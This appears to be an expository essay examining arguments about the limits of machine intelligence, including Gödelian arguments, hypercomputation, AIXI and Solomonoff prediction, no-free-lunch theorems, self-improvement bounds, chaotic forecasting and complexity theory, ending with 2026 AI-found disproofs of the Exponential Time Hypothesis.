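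The philosopher David Chalmers found this version more interesting than the first, but he objected to it in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). As Penrose summarises the objection, the contradiction comes from the mathematician's belief in their own soundness and would arise even if the mathematician were not a computer. Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if the system gives verdicts only on claims that a particular program never halts. He gives the example of an oracle that is always right about such claims and can therefore safely trust itself. The example shows that self-trust can be harmless, but because the oracle isn't a program, it doesn't show that a reasoner who might be a program is entitled to infer "F is sound" from "I am F". Logicians who later tried to formalise the new argument found no consistent theory that expresses it straightforwardly.

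Penrose says that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they could ideally perceive. This makes the argument less relevant to machines, because a computer could rival working mathematicians without reaching that ideal. Penrose also admits that a program might match human mathematical understanding without anyone being able to see that it was sound. He considers this far-fetched because he thinks natural selection would not have favored such a sophisticated program in our ancestors. That may make such a program implausible, but it does not rule one out, so his argument is not a proof.

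### The argument that intelligence cannot be modelled

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also conclude that machines will never have general intelligence, but they don't use Gödel's theorem, and they accept that the mind is entirely physical. They argue that computers can only run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that no adequate model of human intelligence is possible. They say intelligence is the product of a complex system, a human body in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system changes with its context and has no fixed set of possible states, so mathematics can capture it only partially and for limited purposes.

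The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. One of their examples is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 percent a round, but a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has half a percent of the stake left. Machine learning relies on the assumption that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so this assumption always fails and good results in training don't guarantee good results on new data.

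Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee fails if the distribution changes, but that doesn't prove that the machine will fail. Their example of a gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code simulate it perfectly, and a program could learn its rules from a few dozen rounds. They say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on the absence of patterns, which they assert without proof. People also learn from only a finite past, in the same changing world. Landgrebe and Smith believe that the brain copes with new situations anyway, and they define intelligence as this ability. But brains do this without anyone first writing down a mathematical model, so it is unclear why a machine would need one.

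One objection to their view is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer can simulate any physical system. They give three answers:

- The physical form of the Church–Turing thesis is a conjecture. This is correct, and it means that the objection is not a proof that machine intelligence is possible.
- A simulation would need the exact equations and the starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a particular brain particle by particle. It doesn't rule out reaching the same abilities by another route, just as chess programs beat people without simulating a chess player.
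- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one run of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment. But a living person is also a single run and can't predict the environment either. If a simulated brain connected to cameras and a keyboard responded as the original would, it would have general intelligence.

They also answer the objection that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They point out that this result doesn't show that training will find the right network. They add that human behaviour is not a fixed function, because it shifts with context. This second point is easier to answer, since a response that depends on context can be a fixed function of a longer input that includes the context.

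The other main objection cites the high scores of language models on benchmark tests. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of these tests are unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Several companies' models could reproduce some of the published solutions, which suggests the models had seen them in training. When SWE-bench Pro, a harder test designed to prevent this, was released, leading models scored about 23 percent on it, while similar models scored over 70 percent on the older test.

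This evidence weakens the case that high scores prove general ability, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training data. A score of 23 percent on problems chosen to be unfamiliar counts against a strict reading of that prediction. They concede that the audits don't show general intelligence to be impossible. They make a reasonable case that nobody has proved machine intelligence possible, but they don't establish a mathematical limit on it.

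### Machines that would exceed Turing machines

For Penrose's view to be right, the brain would have to use some physical process that no Turing machine can simulate, so missing models alone are not enough to support it. Several people have proposed devices, called hypercomputers, that would use such processes. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) observes that the existing proposals all involve something infinite, such as infinite memory, infinitely many steps or infinitely precise measurement.

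**Infinitely precise numbers.** If a rod's length in metres, written in binary, had 1 as its nth digit when the nth program halts and 0 when it doesn't, anyone who could measure the rod exactly could solve the halting problem. This assumes that a length has infinitely many digits and that someone can read them. But the 33rd digit corresponds to about the width of an atom, and the atoms in a rod are always vibrating, so later digits are lost in noise. Physicists also think a region of limited size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so the rod could not store infinitely many usable digits.

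The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann showed that neural networks could exceed Turing machines if their connection strengths were exact, uncomputable real numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, these networks could not work reliably, because they need unlimited precision. Their builder would also need to know those numbers beforehand. Neural networks on ordinary chips store each connection strength in a fixed number of bits, often 16, so this result doesn't apply to them.

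**Infinitely many steps.** Suppose a machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. It finishes infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could therefore solve the halting problem in the same way as the learner that never stops running, except that a "no" that has not changed after two seconds would be final.

This machine works only if its steps can be arbitrarily short. Its 101st step would last about 8 × 10^-31 seconds, in which light travels less than a millionth of the width of a proton. The parts involved in that step would have to fit within that distance. The mathematician E. B. Davies described how to build such a machine in a world that obeyed Newton's laws, by having each computer build a smaller and faster copy of itself. He also pointed out that atoms and quantum mechanics make this impossible in our world.

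**Seeing the end of an infinite computation.** In general relativity, two clocks that separate and meet again can show different times. If an observer accelerates in a straight line at the strength of Earth's gravity for 20 years by its own clock, a computer that coasts between the same start and finish has about 29,000 years to work. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer can run forever and any signal it sends can reach an observer within a finite time on the observer's clock. If the computer is set to signal when a program stops, and no signal arrives within that time, the program never stops.

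The proposal assumes that our universe contains such a region, perhaps inside a large rotating black hole, and that both computer and observer survive. The computer would need unlimited memory and would have to run forever without failing. Even if it failed only once in a billion years on average, its chance of lasting 10 billion years would be about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of running forever would be zero. A group led by the mathematicians Hajnal Andréka and István Németi is more optimistic and maintains that the idea conflicts with no accepted scientific principle.

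Borsten and Kim disagree in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026). An accelerating observer experiences empty space as warm, and the temperature rises with the acceleration. They show that in ordinary flat space, an observer who can withstand a temperature T for a time τ can speed up a computation by a factor of at most e^(πkTτ/ħ), where k is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. They find similar bounds in several curved spacetimes, including some Malament–Hogarth spacetimes.

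At 300 kelvin, the bound for a single second is a factor of about 10 to the power 5 × 10^13. This is too large to matter in engineering, but it is finite, and solving the halting problem this way requires an infinite factor. The result comes from a recent preprint that works through particular cases and assumes that the observer is a physical body, not a message sent at the speed of light. It is strong evidence against this kind of hypercomputer, but it is not a proof for every possible law of physics.

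### Why quantum computers compute nothing new

A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A list of 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, describes the state of n qubits. Each operation changes the list by multiplication and addition, and the squared size of an amplitude gives the probability of reading the corresponding result at the end. For example, a common one-qubit operation changes the amplitudes (1, 0) to (0.707, 0.707), so 0 and 1 each have a probability of one half. Applying it again gives (1, 0), so the result is certain to be 0.

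A Turing machine can do all this arithmetic to any required precision. If a quantum computer gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question at least two-thirds of the time, a Turing machine can calculate the probability of each answer and choose the more likely one. A quantum computer that solved the halting problem would therefore give us an ordinary program that solved it, which is impossible.

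Simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one may take an enormous amount of memory. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 50 qubits need about 18 million gigabytes, and 300 qubits need more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers are much faster than any known ordinary method at some tasks, but they can't compute any function that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time and memory.

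The argument assumes that the machine's settings are computable numbers. If someone could set a quantum operation to an exact, uncomputable angle, the machine could in principle compute more, but it would have the same problem as the infinitely precise rod. The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum device to determine whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which is an undecidable problem. The device would settle into a lowest-energy state that encodes the answer. Kieu's design also needs infinite precision, and no program can determine in general when the device has reached that state.

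## Bounding what a machine can learn from data

Even a machine that could compute every computable function would have to find out which one describes its surroundings. After the numbers 1, 2 and 4, the next could be 8 (keep doubling), 7 (add 1, then 2, then 3) or anything else. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of data, so a learner must favour some rules over others before it sees the data. Theorists have worked out how well a learner could do with unlimited computing power, which provides a benchmark for real learners.

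### Solomonoff prediction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every possible program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^-L, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Shorter programs therefore start with more weight, but every computable explanation starts with some. The learner discards every program whose output conflicts with the data. It then gives each possible next symbol a probability equal to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs predicting that symbol.

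Suppose there are only three programs. A prints 0 forever and is 5 bits long, B repeats 0001 and is 7 bits long, and C prints three 0s followed by endless 1s and is 8 bits long. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1. After the data 000, only A predicts another 0, so the learner gives 0 a probability of 8/11, or about 73 percent. If a 1 arrives instead, it rules out A, and B has twice the weight of C.

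The learner makes at most K errors, where K is the algorithmic complexity of the sequence, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. An error here means giving the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less. The shortest program starts with weight 2^-K and is never discarded, so the probability that the learner gives to the whole true sequence never falls below 2^-K. Each error at least halves this probability, which can happen at most K times. A sequence with a 1,000-bit program therefore causes at most 1,000 errors, however long the sequence continues.

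*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a similar bound for random data. If a 1,000-bit program describes the true probabilities, and a forecaster who knows them makes a million errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most about 54,000 more.

Program lengths depend on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator. The bigger obstacle is that no machine can carry out the method exactly, because it would have to determine which programs will eventually print another symbol, which is a form of the halting problem. An ordinary computer can approach the ideal predictions by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't determine how close its predictions are.

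### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

AIXI extends the method from predicting to acting. In each round it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It weights every program that might be producing these responses by 2^-length, and discards those that conflict with what has happened so far. It then picks the action with the highest average total reward, assuming that its later choices will also be the best available.

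Suppose two programs remain, and the first is two bits shorter, so it has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The agent can press a left button, which gives a reward of 1 under both programs, or a right button, which gives 0 under the first and 3 under the second. With one round left, the right button gives 0.6 on average, so AIXI presses left. With ten rounds left, pressing left every time gives a total of 10. Trying the right button once and then pressing whichever button is better gives 9 with probability 0.8 and 30 with probability 0.2, an average of 13.2. AIXI therefore experiments when enough rounds remain to use what it learns, without a separate rule for curiosity.

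Genewein and colleagues define intelligence by an average score over all computable tasks. This is the Legg–Hutter measure, named after Hutter and fellow computer scientist Shane Legg. It uses the same weights as AIXI, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. They point out that other agents may still get a higher reward in particular environments, though none has a higher average. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of the Earth perform better on it. Hutter adds that a robot starting from nothing may run down its battery before it can learn to recharge it.

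The score also depends heavily on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a language that gives a large weight to a world with one unusual rule. The world behaves normally while the agent follows some arbitrary routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that uses this language keeps to the routine unless it expects almost no reward from it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. A Solomonoff predictor recovers from a bad choice of language because its predictions don't affect what data it receives.

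Such an AIXI can score close to the minimum when measured in a different language, and any computable agent can score close to the maximum in a language chosen to suit it. Hutter had also proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every agent has this property, even one that always repeats the same action.

AIXI is also harder to approximate than Solomonoff prediction. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that even a program that can revise its answer forever cannot always settle on AIXI's exact choices. One reason is that it can't always determine whether two actions are exactly tied. If any action within a small margin of the best is acceptable, and future reward is defined slightly differently, some program of this kind can settle on such an action, but nobody can know when it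 has. AIXI is therefore an upper bound on one kind of average, but no one can calculate that bound.

### The cost of a computable version

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run, called AIXItl. It considers only programs up to l bits long and allows each one t steps per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl keeps only the programs for which it has found a proof that they never overestimate this reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

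There are about 2^l programs to run, so each round takes about t × 2^l steps. The table assumes that t is a million and the computer does 10^18 steps a second.

| Longest program, l | Number of programs | Time for one action |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (5 characters of text) | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years |
| 8,000 bits (1,000 characters) | 10^2408 | 10^2389 years |

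Before its first action, AIXItl also has to check every possible proof up to some length, which takes even longer because a proof about a program is usually longer than the program. Checking proofs of just 200 bits takes about 6 × 10^64 steps.

Hutter summarises the theorem by saying that if any computable solution to artificial intelligence exists, AIXItl is such a solution. The theorem still leaves the problem unsolved in practice. The computation required grows exponentially with program length, so even a much faster computer could handle only slightly longer programs. The guarantee also covers only programs that can justify their actions by proof. Hutter expects a direct implementation to work, at best, in toy environments.

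### No free lunch

Solomonoff's method works because it favours simple explanations. Without such a preference, no learner is better than another. Suppose each of three objects is labelled yes or no, and a learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible labellings, exactly two fit the labels the learner has seen, one with yes for the third object and one with no. If all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time.

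David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem of this kind for search in 1997. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) states it for the average over all functions from one finite set to another. On this average, any two search methods that never test the same point twice are equally likely to find any given list of values. A method that looks for a mountain's summit by walking downhill therefore does as well, on average, as one that walks uphill.

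Real problems aren't a uniform sample of all possible problems. Nearly all possible data sets have no pattern. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more, because there are too few short programs to generate them. Yet ordinary compression software shrinks English text to about a third of its size. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems produce unusually simple data and that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. They found that networks designed for images could also compress data from seemingly unrelated fields.

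Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for the search theorem in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. All methods do equally well on a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the inputs of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. But shuffling the hours in a record of a day's temperatures produces a jagged record unlike any real day. They conclude that practical classes of problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

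But regularity alone doesn't justify any particular method. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) shows that if one method beats another under some assumptions about which problems are likely, it must do worse under others. A learner's assumptions therefore have to fit the world it is in, and only experience can show that they do.

Yampolskiy cites the theorem as an obstacle to self-improvement, arguing that a program searching for better minds has no information to narrow the search. This would be true of a search through random programs. But a real self-improving program changes parts of code that already works, and small changes usually leave most of the code's behaviour intact, which is the kind of regularity the theorem assumes is absent.

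### Why a general predictor must be complex

If ideal prediction is uncomputable, one might still hope for a short, computable program that learns nearly everything. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), proved that no such program exists. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence of 0s and 1s if it makes only finitely many errors on it, and he sets no limit on time, memory or data. The proof has three steps:

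1. Take any computable predictor. Build a sequence by running the predictor at each point and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is wrong every time.
2. The program for this sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
3. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least about n.

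Legg also shows that a predictor of roughly that size is enough. It stores the number of programs up to n bits long that keep printing forever. It runs all programs up to that length until this many have printed enough symbols, then uses one that agrees with the data so far to predict the next symbol. For n = 1,000, the stored number takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length. No general method can find the stored number, so the proof shows that the predictor exists but not how to build it.

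The required size is not a practical obstacle, because learning every sequence of complexity up to a million bits takes a predictor of about 125 kilobytes, far smaller than today's language models. The theorem also applies only to predictors that must learn every sequence up to that complexity, including those built to defeat them. Most natural sequences are not built that way, although a trading program may face something similar if its rivals have a copy of its code. A simple predictor can also learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 eventually succeeds on a million random bits followed by endless 0s.

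### Whether self-improvement can add information

Legg's theorem seems to support a common argument against self-improvement. If a powerful predictor must be complex, the argument goes, a simple program can't become one on its own because it can't make itself more complex. Yampolskiy reports the computer scientist Matt Mahoney's proof that a self-improving program gains very little algorithmic complexity, and infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

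The bound on complexity is correct and easy to derive. Suppose a program rewrites itself n times without any input. Anyone can reproduce the last version from the first version, the number n, and a short instruction to run n rounds. The last version's complexity is therefore at most that of the first, plus a fixed overhead, plus the bits needed to write n. In a standard code that Legg uses, writing n takes at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits. That is about 41 bits for a billion rounds and about 114 bits, or under 15 bytes, for 10^30 rounds.

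Yampolskiy also cites the stronger claim that a machine cannot output another machine of greater complexity. Taken literally, this is false, because a short program that prints every possible string in turn will eventually print strings far more complex than itself. The bound still holds, because picking out one of those strings requires its position in the output, and that number contains most of the string's complexity.

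The weak step in this argument is the one from complexity to knowledge or ability. For example, a program might start with only the rules of noughts and crosses and choose its moves at random. It then plays out every line from each of the 5,478 possible positions and stores the best move for each in 4 bits. With the resulting table of about 22,000 bits, it never loses again. If the original program was 3,000 bits long, the table's complexity is only slightly above 3,000 bits, because the original program can regenerate it. The program has therefore gone from random to perfect play without gaining any information in this technical sense.

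Larger games work the same way. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) mentions a 1,000-game match in which it decisively beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine. AlphaZero's network held millions of numbers, but a programmer with the training code, the starting value of the random-number generator and enough computing time could reproduce them.

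Facts implied by what a machine already has may be useless to it until it works them out. Hutter's example is a coded message. The public key determines the secret factors needed to read the message, so a codebreaker has almost all the information it needs, in the technical sense, but lacks the enormous amount of computing needed to find the factors.

The bound matters for a machine cut off from the world, since computing can't make up for missing information. A camera that supplies a million random bits a second can add more complexity in a thousandth of a second than 10^30 rounds of isolated self-improvement. Most proposed self-improving machines would receive data continuously, so the bound doesn't apply to them, though they may have to wait for experiments to finish.

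Hutter raises a more serious version of the objection, that evolution may have stored information in our genes that guides human thinking and that a short program would take far too long to work out. But the genome limits how much information this could be. It has about 3.1 billion letters at 2 bits each, or less than 800 megabytes, and much human knowledge is already available in writing. It is still unknown whether the genes contain something essential that machines couldn't find in another way, and the complexity bound does not answer that question.

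### The Gödel machine

If a program can improve itself by computing alone, it still has to determine which changes are improvements. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does this by proof. One part works on its task while another searches for proofs about the machine. Its axioms describe its hardware, starting code, goal and assumptions about its surroundings. It replaces its code only after proving that switching now has a higher expected value than continuing to search. Because this comparison includes all the changes it might find later, it won't accept a small gain that it can prove would block a larger one.

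Some changes are easy to justify by proof. A simple method takes about 10^12 steps to sort a million items and a good one takes about 2 × 10^7, and a short proof shows that both give the same result. But a larger neural network will translate better only if future texts resemble past ones, and no proof can establish that without assuming it. The machine could add that assumption to its axioms, but its proofs would then be only as reliable as the assumption.

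Löb's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, also limits how a Gödel machine can approve its successors. The theorem implies that a consistent proof system of the kind the machine uses cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The machine therefore can't approve a successor with the same axioms on the general ground that the successor's proofs will be reliable, but it can still approve particular changes whose effects it can prove directly.

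The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests, which take much less computing than proofs but can mislead. If an old and a new version both have a true success rate of 50% and each attempts 1,000 separate tasks, their scores will typically differ by about 2.2 percentage points through chance alone. Reducing that difference to 1 point takes 5,000 tasks per version. A machine that tries 100 worthless changes and keeps every one that scores at least two standard deviations better will keep about two of them. Yampolskiy worries that undetected errors could build up in this way over many generations. Repeating the tests on new tasks reduces the risk but requires more computing and data.

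### Forecasting chaotic systems

Even a learner that knows the exact laws of a system may be unable to predict it for long. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they double every d days, an error that starts at size e grows to e × 2^(T/d) after T days. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable size E, so the forecast horizon is

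T = d × log₂(E/e).

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, the starting error is 0.1 degrees, and an error of 3.2 degrees makes the forecast useless. The error can double five times before reaching that limit, so the forecast is useful for 10 days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately allows about ten more doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024, and so adds about 20 days. Measuring a million times more accurately adds about 40. Every two extra days require one more bit of precision in each measurement, and no amount of computing can make up for missing precision.

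*Limits of the Technological Singularity* shows how measurement error limits forecasting, using a formula that squares a number and subtracts 1.9 once a second. If the starting value is wrong by one ten-billionth, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Making the measurement a million times more precise extends this only to 74 seconds. In an example with three bodies moving under gravity, reducing the error from 10^-10 to 10^-35 metres makes the forecast last 5.6 times as long.

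The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly more capable than people, if at all. These examples don't support that conclusion. Many useful predictions aren't chaotic, such as the dates of eclipses or the strength of a bridge. A chaotic system can also have predictable averages, so forecasters know that July will be warmer than January in London without predicting any day's weather. And a machine that can act doesn't need a long forecast, because it can repeatedly measure and correct the system, much as people do to keep a bicycle upright. If it does this every two days, errors have time to double only once between corrections.

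The paper also reports a test in which Stockfish analysed 100 chess positions. Beyond about half a million positions searched, doubling the search changed the chosen move only about 5 percent of the time. This shows diminishing returns for one program's search method. AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish suggests that a better way of judging positions can help where a deeper search does not. The paper estimates that finding a better move 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games.

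The forecast horizon for weather may be more limited than the formula suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small air movements become unpredictable faster than large ones. An error in describing a gust soon spoils the forecast for a thunderstorm, and then for a larger weather system. Measuring finer details therefore extends the forecast by less and less time.

A simplified version of Lorenz's argument shows how the horizon can be finite. In one standard model of turbulence, errors spread faster at smaller scales. Each time the scale is halved, the time an error takes to spread to movements twice as large falls to 0.63 of its previous value. If the last step, up to the largest weather systems, takes 5 days, the step before it takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2 days, and so on. Even infinitely many steps add up to only about 13.5 days. Measuring details down to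 a thousandth of the largest scale already brings the horizon within about three hours of that limit. The gain of 20 days from better measurements assumed that even tiny errors take two days to double, which would be false if he is right.

His conclusion depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided between large and small movements. If small movements had much less energy, each step could take equally long, and the forecast horizon would keep growing as measurements became more precise. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the measurements. If that is right, a self-learning computer could make forecasts for the next two weeks or so cheaper and more accurate, but it could not predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months away.

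## Using results about hard problems

A machine may have all the information it needs to solve a problem and still lack the time to finish the calculation. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems need, have proved a few limits of this kind. The most often quoted limits depend on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 two AI companies published disproofs of one of the most widely used of these assumptions.

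### P, NP and 3-SAT

Suppose someone is deciding which of 100 people to invite to a party, subject to 400 conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". This is a 3-SAT problem. Each person is a variable that is true if they are invited and false if not, and each condition, called a clause, joins at most three variables or their opposites with "or". The question is whether any guest list meets every clause. Checking a proposed list takes at most 1,200 lookups, but trying every list could take 2^100 attempts, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

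P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a proof, such as a guest list, that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, but most researchers suspect they differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023).

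3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and a program can translate any NP problem into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered NP-complete problems in the early 1970s. They used clauses to describe the program that checks proofs for an NP problem. One variable stands for each bit of the program's memory at each step, and the clauses require each step to follow from the one before and the last step to accept the proof. All the clauses can be true together only if some proof passes the check.

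Many translations are much simpler. To colour a map of 50 countries and 120 borders with three colours, we can use three variables per country, one for each colour. One clause per country requires that country to be red, green or blue, and three clauses per border stop the neighbours from sharing a colour. The result has 150 variables and 410 clauses, and any solution gives a colouring.

A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. But small differences between problems matter. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) points out that a polynomial-time method already exists if every clause has at most two variables.

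### Limits that mathematicians have proved

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, some yes-or-no problem takes about n³ steps but has no method that takes only about n². The proof adapts the program Contrary from the halting problem:

1. Write a program D that takes the text of any program p, n characters long. D runs p on p's own text, but cuts the run off once D itself has used n³ steps.
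2. If p answered yes in that time, D answers no. Otherwise D answers yes.
3. D always finishes in about n³ steps, so the question it answers can't need more than that.
4. Suppose a program q answered the same question in at most 100n² steps. Simulating q takes only slightly longer than running it, so if we pad q's text with enough blank lines, q finishes before the cut-off. D then gives the opposite answer to q, so q doesn't answer the same question after all.

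The same argument shows that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time method, whether or not P equals NP. One natural example is deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n by n board, as Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981. J. M. Robson proved the same for checkers in 1984. These theorems describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the board, so they set no limit on any one board. For example, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer solved ordinary checkers in 2007.

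Quantum computers have a proved limit too. Suppose one item among N is marked, and the only way to find it is to check items. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 checks on average. Grover's algorithm, published by Lov Grover in 1996, needs about (π/4)√N. It starts with the same amplitude for every item. With four items, each amplitude is 0.5. Each round first reverses the sign of the marked item's amplitude, which gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in this example. It then reflects every amplitude about their average, 0.25, so −0.5 becomes 1 and 0.5 becomes 0. The computer reads out the marked item with certainty after this single round. With a million items, it takes about 785 rounds.

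Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum method can give more than a square-root speed-up on unstructured search, and Christof Zalka later proved that the factor of π/4 in the number of rounds is also the best possible. To find a 128-bit encryption key by search alone, a quantum computer would need about 1.4 × 10^19 rounds, or 460 years at 10^9 rounds a second. A million quantum computers sharing the work would be only a thousand times faster. For a 256-bit key, one machine would need about 8 × 10^21 years.

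Grover's bound applies only when a computer has no source of information besides checking items. The factors of a large number have a mathematical structure that Peter Shor's quantum algorithm uses to find them in polynomial time. An algorithm can also inspect a 3-SAT formula directly, so the bound doesn't prove that 3-SAT is hard for quantum computers.

### What P ≠ NP would tell us

The claim that no computer can solve 3-SAT efficiently depends on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't establish how long NP-complete problems take, as the Institute for Advanced Study's *Do NP-Hard Problems Require Exponential Time?* explains. If the best method for 3-SAT took 1.0001^n steps for a formula with n variables, its running time would be exponential, but a formula with 100,000 variables would need only about 22,000 steps.

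NP-complete problems also differ widely in how long they take to solve exactly, as *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* (Impagliazzo and Paturi, 2013) emphasises. Knowing that a problem is NP-complete therefore gives little help in estimating what a machine can do with it. Some published claims go further than anyone has proved. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson dismisses one such paper, "SAT requires exhaustive search" in *Frontiers of Computer Science*, as nonsense. For 3-SAT, at least, researchers have known faster methods than exhaustive search for decades.

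### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its disproof

Trying every assignment for a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes about 2^n steps. An algorithm from 1985 cut this to about 1.618^n. By 2019 the best bounds were 1.328^n without random choices and 1.307^n with them, according to Gaspers's lecture slides, *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2019). In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some fixed number c above 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If this Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true, the base of the exponential can't get arbitrarily close to 1.

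People often describe ETH as stronger than it was. In The Standard (2026), AFP described it as the idea that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. ETH was compatible with exhaustive search, which takes about 10^15 steps for 50 variables, but also with a method that takes 1.307^50 steps, or only about 650,000.

Researchers used ETH as a starting point for hundreds of other results. If a fast method for some problem would give a fast method for 3-SAT, then ETH rules out both. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic released a separate one the same day. AI models found both. Each proof gives an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is at most

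2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. As n grows, log log n becomes much smaller than √(log n), so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which ETH had declared impossible. The algorithms also count the solutions, and they work for clauses of any fixed length.

The square root comes from the way Anthropic's algorithm repeats one step. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains that the algorithm turns the formula into a network of K linked tables and counts solutions by combining them. It rewrites the links between tables as a sum of terms that are easier to calculate, merges groups of tables, and repeats. Each extra level squares K but multiplies the exponent by only about 0.71, or 1/√2. Since squaring K doubles its logarithm, the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K). Four levels cut the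 exponent to a quarter, but they need K^16 tables. The extra factor of log log n comes from formulas with many clauses, which the algorithm must first break into sparser ones.

There is good evidence that the disproof is correct. OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and that it checked the proof the next day with Lean, software that verifies every step of a formal proof (Enter.co, *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*). According to theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but one that is still enough to disprove ETH. Anthropic's proof also has a Lean version.

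The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs that give somewhat slower algorithms. Kintali's proof shows that for any ε above 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(εn) steps. It simplifies OpenAI's argument, so it isn't independent confirmation, but simplifying a proof is a good way to find mistakes in it. When he wrote, Fortnow had not checked the proof himself but considered it safe to assume that ETH was false.

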